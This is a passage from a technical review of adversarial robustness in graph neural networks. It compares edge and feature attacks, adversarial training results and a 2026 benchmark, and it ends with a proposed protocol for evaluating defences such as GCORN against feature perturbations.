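To rule out memorisation, Gosch and colleagues remove the test and validation nodes from the training graph and add them only for evaluation. On most graphs, they train with labels for 20 nodes per class and test on 10% of all nodes. Self-training can still use the remaining unlabelled nodes, since none of them will be tested.

They attack each model directly, using two related methods. PR-BCD is a version of PGD that considers a random subset of possible edges at each step and limits only the total number of changes. LR-BCD keeps that limit and also lets each node gain or lose at most half as many edges as it has. The table gives accuracy on Citeseer in per cent, averaged over three splits, with a total budget equal to 25% of the test nodes' edges.

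| Model | Training | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN | Against LR-BCD | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| Attention network | Ordinary | 68.4 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
| Attention network | Against PR-BCD | 73.1 | 55.6 | 59.8 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Ordinary | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN | Against LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
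| GPRGNN | Against PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Adversarial training helped on nodes the model had never seen. Training GPRGNN against LR-BCD raised its accuracy by 19.3 points under the same attack and by 15.0 under PR-BCD. Training against PR-BCD raised it by 18.4 points under the same attack and by 17.7 under LR-BCD. The gain carries over between the two attacks, though they use nearly the same search.

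PR-BCD must have missed more damaging perturbations when attacking the attention network. It may use any perturbation that LR-BCD may use, so its worst case can't be milder, yet both versions of the network were more accurate under PR-BCD than under LR-BCD. The 59.8% accuracy that the adversarially trained version kept under its own training attack is therefore too high. A later evolutionary search by Akhondzadeh and colleagues found more damaging edge changes than the best earlier attack, so the other figures may also be too high.

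Randomised smoothing can check robustness without relying on any attack. Under smoothing, ordinary GPRGNN's predictions were both correct and certified against three added edges for 44.1% of nodes, compared with 69.1% for GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD.

The limit per node also affects what the model learns. In a small demonstration, GPRGNN trained without this limit learned to ignore the graph almost entirely, because the attacker could replace whole neighbourhoods. If the feature budget is too large, a model could instead learn to ignore the features.

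All these experiments change edges. The inductive set-up would work in the same way for feature attacks, but the gains might be different.

### The feature tests in a 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues returned to transductive testing in May 2026, but did not include adversarial training. Their benchmark used 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them to choose model settings. They trained each model three times on each of five random splits per graph, except for the largest graph, ogbn-arxiv, which had one split. In each experiment, they attacked 50 correctly classified nodes: ten with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten with the largest margins, ten with the smallest, and ten chosen at random.

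Most of the tests change edges. A smaller set uses versions of five attacks that change node features, against four undefended models on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. The paper lists 9,000 expected runs and 2,250 actual runs for this smaller set, but its overall total includes all 9,000.

Nettack had the best average rank at 1.52. The fast gradient attack (FGA), which picks the changes with the strongest gradients, came second at 2.56. PGD had an average rank of about 3.9 out of five in the evasion tests. The next table gives the percentage of targets misclassified after five changes at test time. SGA searches a small part of the graph around the target, and PNA is a GNN that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours.

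| Graph | Model | FGA | Nettack | PGD | PR-BCD | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 64.1 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| Cora | PNA | 61.7 | 64.1 | 46.8 | 55.1 | 57.9 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 60.7 | 59.2 | 54.9 | 63.2 | 57.2 |
| Citeseer | PNA | 54.1 | 63.6 | 36.9 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| PubMed | GCN | 59.2 | 58.9 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 56.0 |
| PubMed | PNA | 62.5 | 63.5 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 53.2 |

These rankings are weak evidence against PGD as a method. Ngo and colleagues computed its perturbations on a separate GCN and transferred them to the model under attack. Where they describe PGD and the feature tests, they do not explain how they adapted the attack to features or whether they used random restarts. PR-BCD is closely related to PGD, yet it had the highest success rate against the GCN on Cora and Citeseer. PGD's success rate against PNA on Citeseer fell from 40.7% with three changes to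 36.9% with five. An attacker with a larger budget can always do at least as much damage, so either the search or the transfer to PNA worked poorly.

It is also unclear whether these tests changed only features. With one change per target, the feature versions of the five attacks had success rates of 27.2% to 31.1% against the GCN on Cora, compared with 26.3% to 32.1% for the edge versions. The two rates for each attack differed by at most 2.3 points on Cora and 1.5 points on PubMed. This similarity is surprising, because a changed edge usually does more damage than a flipped word.

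Mafi and colleagues restricted Nettack to feature changes and found that flipping five words in the target paper succeeded for 19.5% of Cora papers, compared with 63.3% in the benchmark. Different targets may explain part of the gap. The feature versions of the benchmark's attacks may also have been able to change edges, since the benchmark defines a joint budget for edges and features. If so, PGD's rank is weak evidence of how well it searches for feature changes.

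### Nodes with many links

In the benchmark's feature tests, attacks succeeded against 11.92% of targets with many links and 94.85% of those with few. The closed-form attack of Mafi and colleagues puts more of the perturbation on nodes with many links, which appears to conflict with this. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark tests attacks on one target at a time, while the closed-form attack is designed to change scores across the whole graph.

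In a linear two-layer GCN, each account's scores are a weighted sum of features, with the weights given by the account's row of Â². For example, one account might have a single friend and another 99. In this example, every friend and every friend of a friend has five links, counting the self-link, and the friends are not linked to one another.

| | Account with 1 friend | Account with 99 friends |
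|---|---|---|
| Weight of its own features in its own scores | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Total weight of all features in its scores | 0.76 | 3.78 |
| Share that comes from its own features | 46% | 5% |
| Total weight of its features in other accounts' scores | 0.41 | 3.59 |

An attacker who alters the popular account's own features changes only 5% of what determines its label. But the same alteration has almost nine times as much total effect on other accounts as altering the account with one friend. Popular accounts are therefore difficult targets but useful to alter when the aim is to affect the whole graph. Finkelshtein and colleagues found that an attacker trying to mislabel one particular account does better to alter a neighbour with few links.

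How a target's number of links affects attack success also depends on the budget. Ngo and colleagues allow between one and five changes for every target. In their edge tests on Cora, the three strongest attacks succeeded against 88% of undefended targets with one link, 61% of those with five and 31% of those with ten. Mujkanovic and colleagues let the number of edge changes grow with the target's number of links, and their success rate did not depend on how many links the target had. In their tests of global edge attacks, nodes with few links and nodes with many failed about equally often.

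Zügner and Günnemann suggest that when each node has its own feature budget, a target with more links gives the attacker more places to make changes. Anyone who claims that nodes with many links are robust therefore needs to state both the budget and which nodes the attacker can alter.

### Other settings that change the ranking

GNNGuard was the best defence on citation graphs in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. On Cora, the optimised attacks that could change one edge succeeded on 26% to 32% of the GCN's targets but only 7% to 8% of GNNGuard's. But GNNGuard had no meaningful advantage over a GCN under the adaptive attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues. Ngo and colleagues' benchmark omits attacks designed to bypass a defence's main mechanism, and running PR-BCD directly on the defended models made only a marginal difference.

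No edge attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions on Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages. GNNGuard had removed every edge, because linked pages in this graph tend to be dissimilar. The resulting model is immune to edge changes but, as in the text attacks described earlier, can use only a page's own features.

The benchmark also includes an independent comparison of GCORN with a GCN, though only under edge changes. Averaged over seven attacks with one change each, GCORN misclassified 22.3% of its targets on Cora and the GCN misclassified 26.7%. On Citeseer, the rates were 19.5% and 25.4%. GCORN had a small advantage under these attacks, most of which were transferred. The benchmark's feature tests included no defended models.

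Choosing model settings on validation data, as a real user would, changed attack success by an average of 5.2 points, and by as much as 19.1 points, compared with fixed settings. Many reported gains are no larger than that. A largely random edge attack beat all the optimised attacks in 26 of 30 tests on GRAND, so testing only the optimised attacks would have overstated GRAND's robustness.

### A protocol for feature attacks

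These results suggest a way to test whether a defence such as GCORN resists feature changes better than an ordinary GCN.

1. State whether the budget limits each value, each node or the whole matrix, and compare its size with that of a typical feature vector. Test several budgets, up to the point where label propagation is more accurate than either model.
2. Remove the test nodes from the training graph. Use at least five splits, train each model several times per split, and tune the GCN as carefully as the defence.
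3. Attack each model directly with several losses, such as cross-entropy restricted to correctly classified nodes, the plain margin and the hyperbolic tangent of the margin.
4. For each loss, start from zero, from five random points, from the best perturbation found on the other model, and from both signs of the closed-form attack.
5. Fit the attack to the defence. GCORN needs no special treatment, because its trained weights are ordinary matrices. For NoisyGNN, average the gradients over the noise, and for GNNGuard, lift the cut-off during the search. Measure the final damage on the complete defence, after rounding any binary features.
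6. Run global attacks as well as attacks on single targets. Choose targets with many links, few links, large margins and small margins, plus some at random, and report each group separately. Let the attacker alter only the target in one test and only its neighbours in another.
7. Try random feature changes of the same size. If they do more damage than PGD, or if PGD does less damage with a larger budget, improve the search before drawing conclusions.
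8. Compare the models by the lowest accuracy that any allowed perturbation achieved. For a global attack, this must come from a single feature matrix.

The global part of this protocol takes little compute on a small graph. Running 40 steps for each combination of three losses and nine starting points takes 1,080 forward and backward passes. Repeating this for five budgets and 15 trained copies takes 81,000 passes per type of model, or about 14 minutes at 10 milliseconds per pass. Attacking 50 targets separately would take about 11 hours at the same speed, and less if each pass covers only the target's receptive field.
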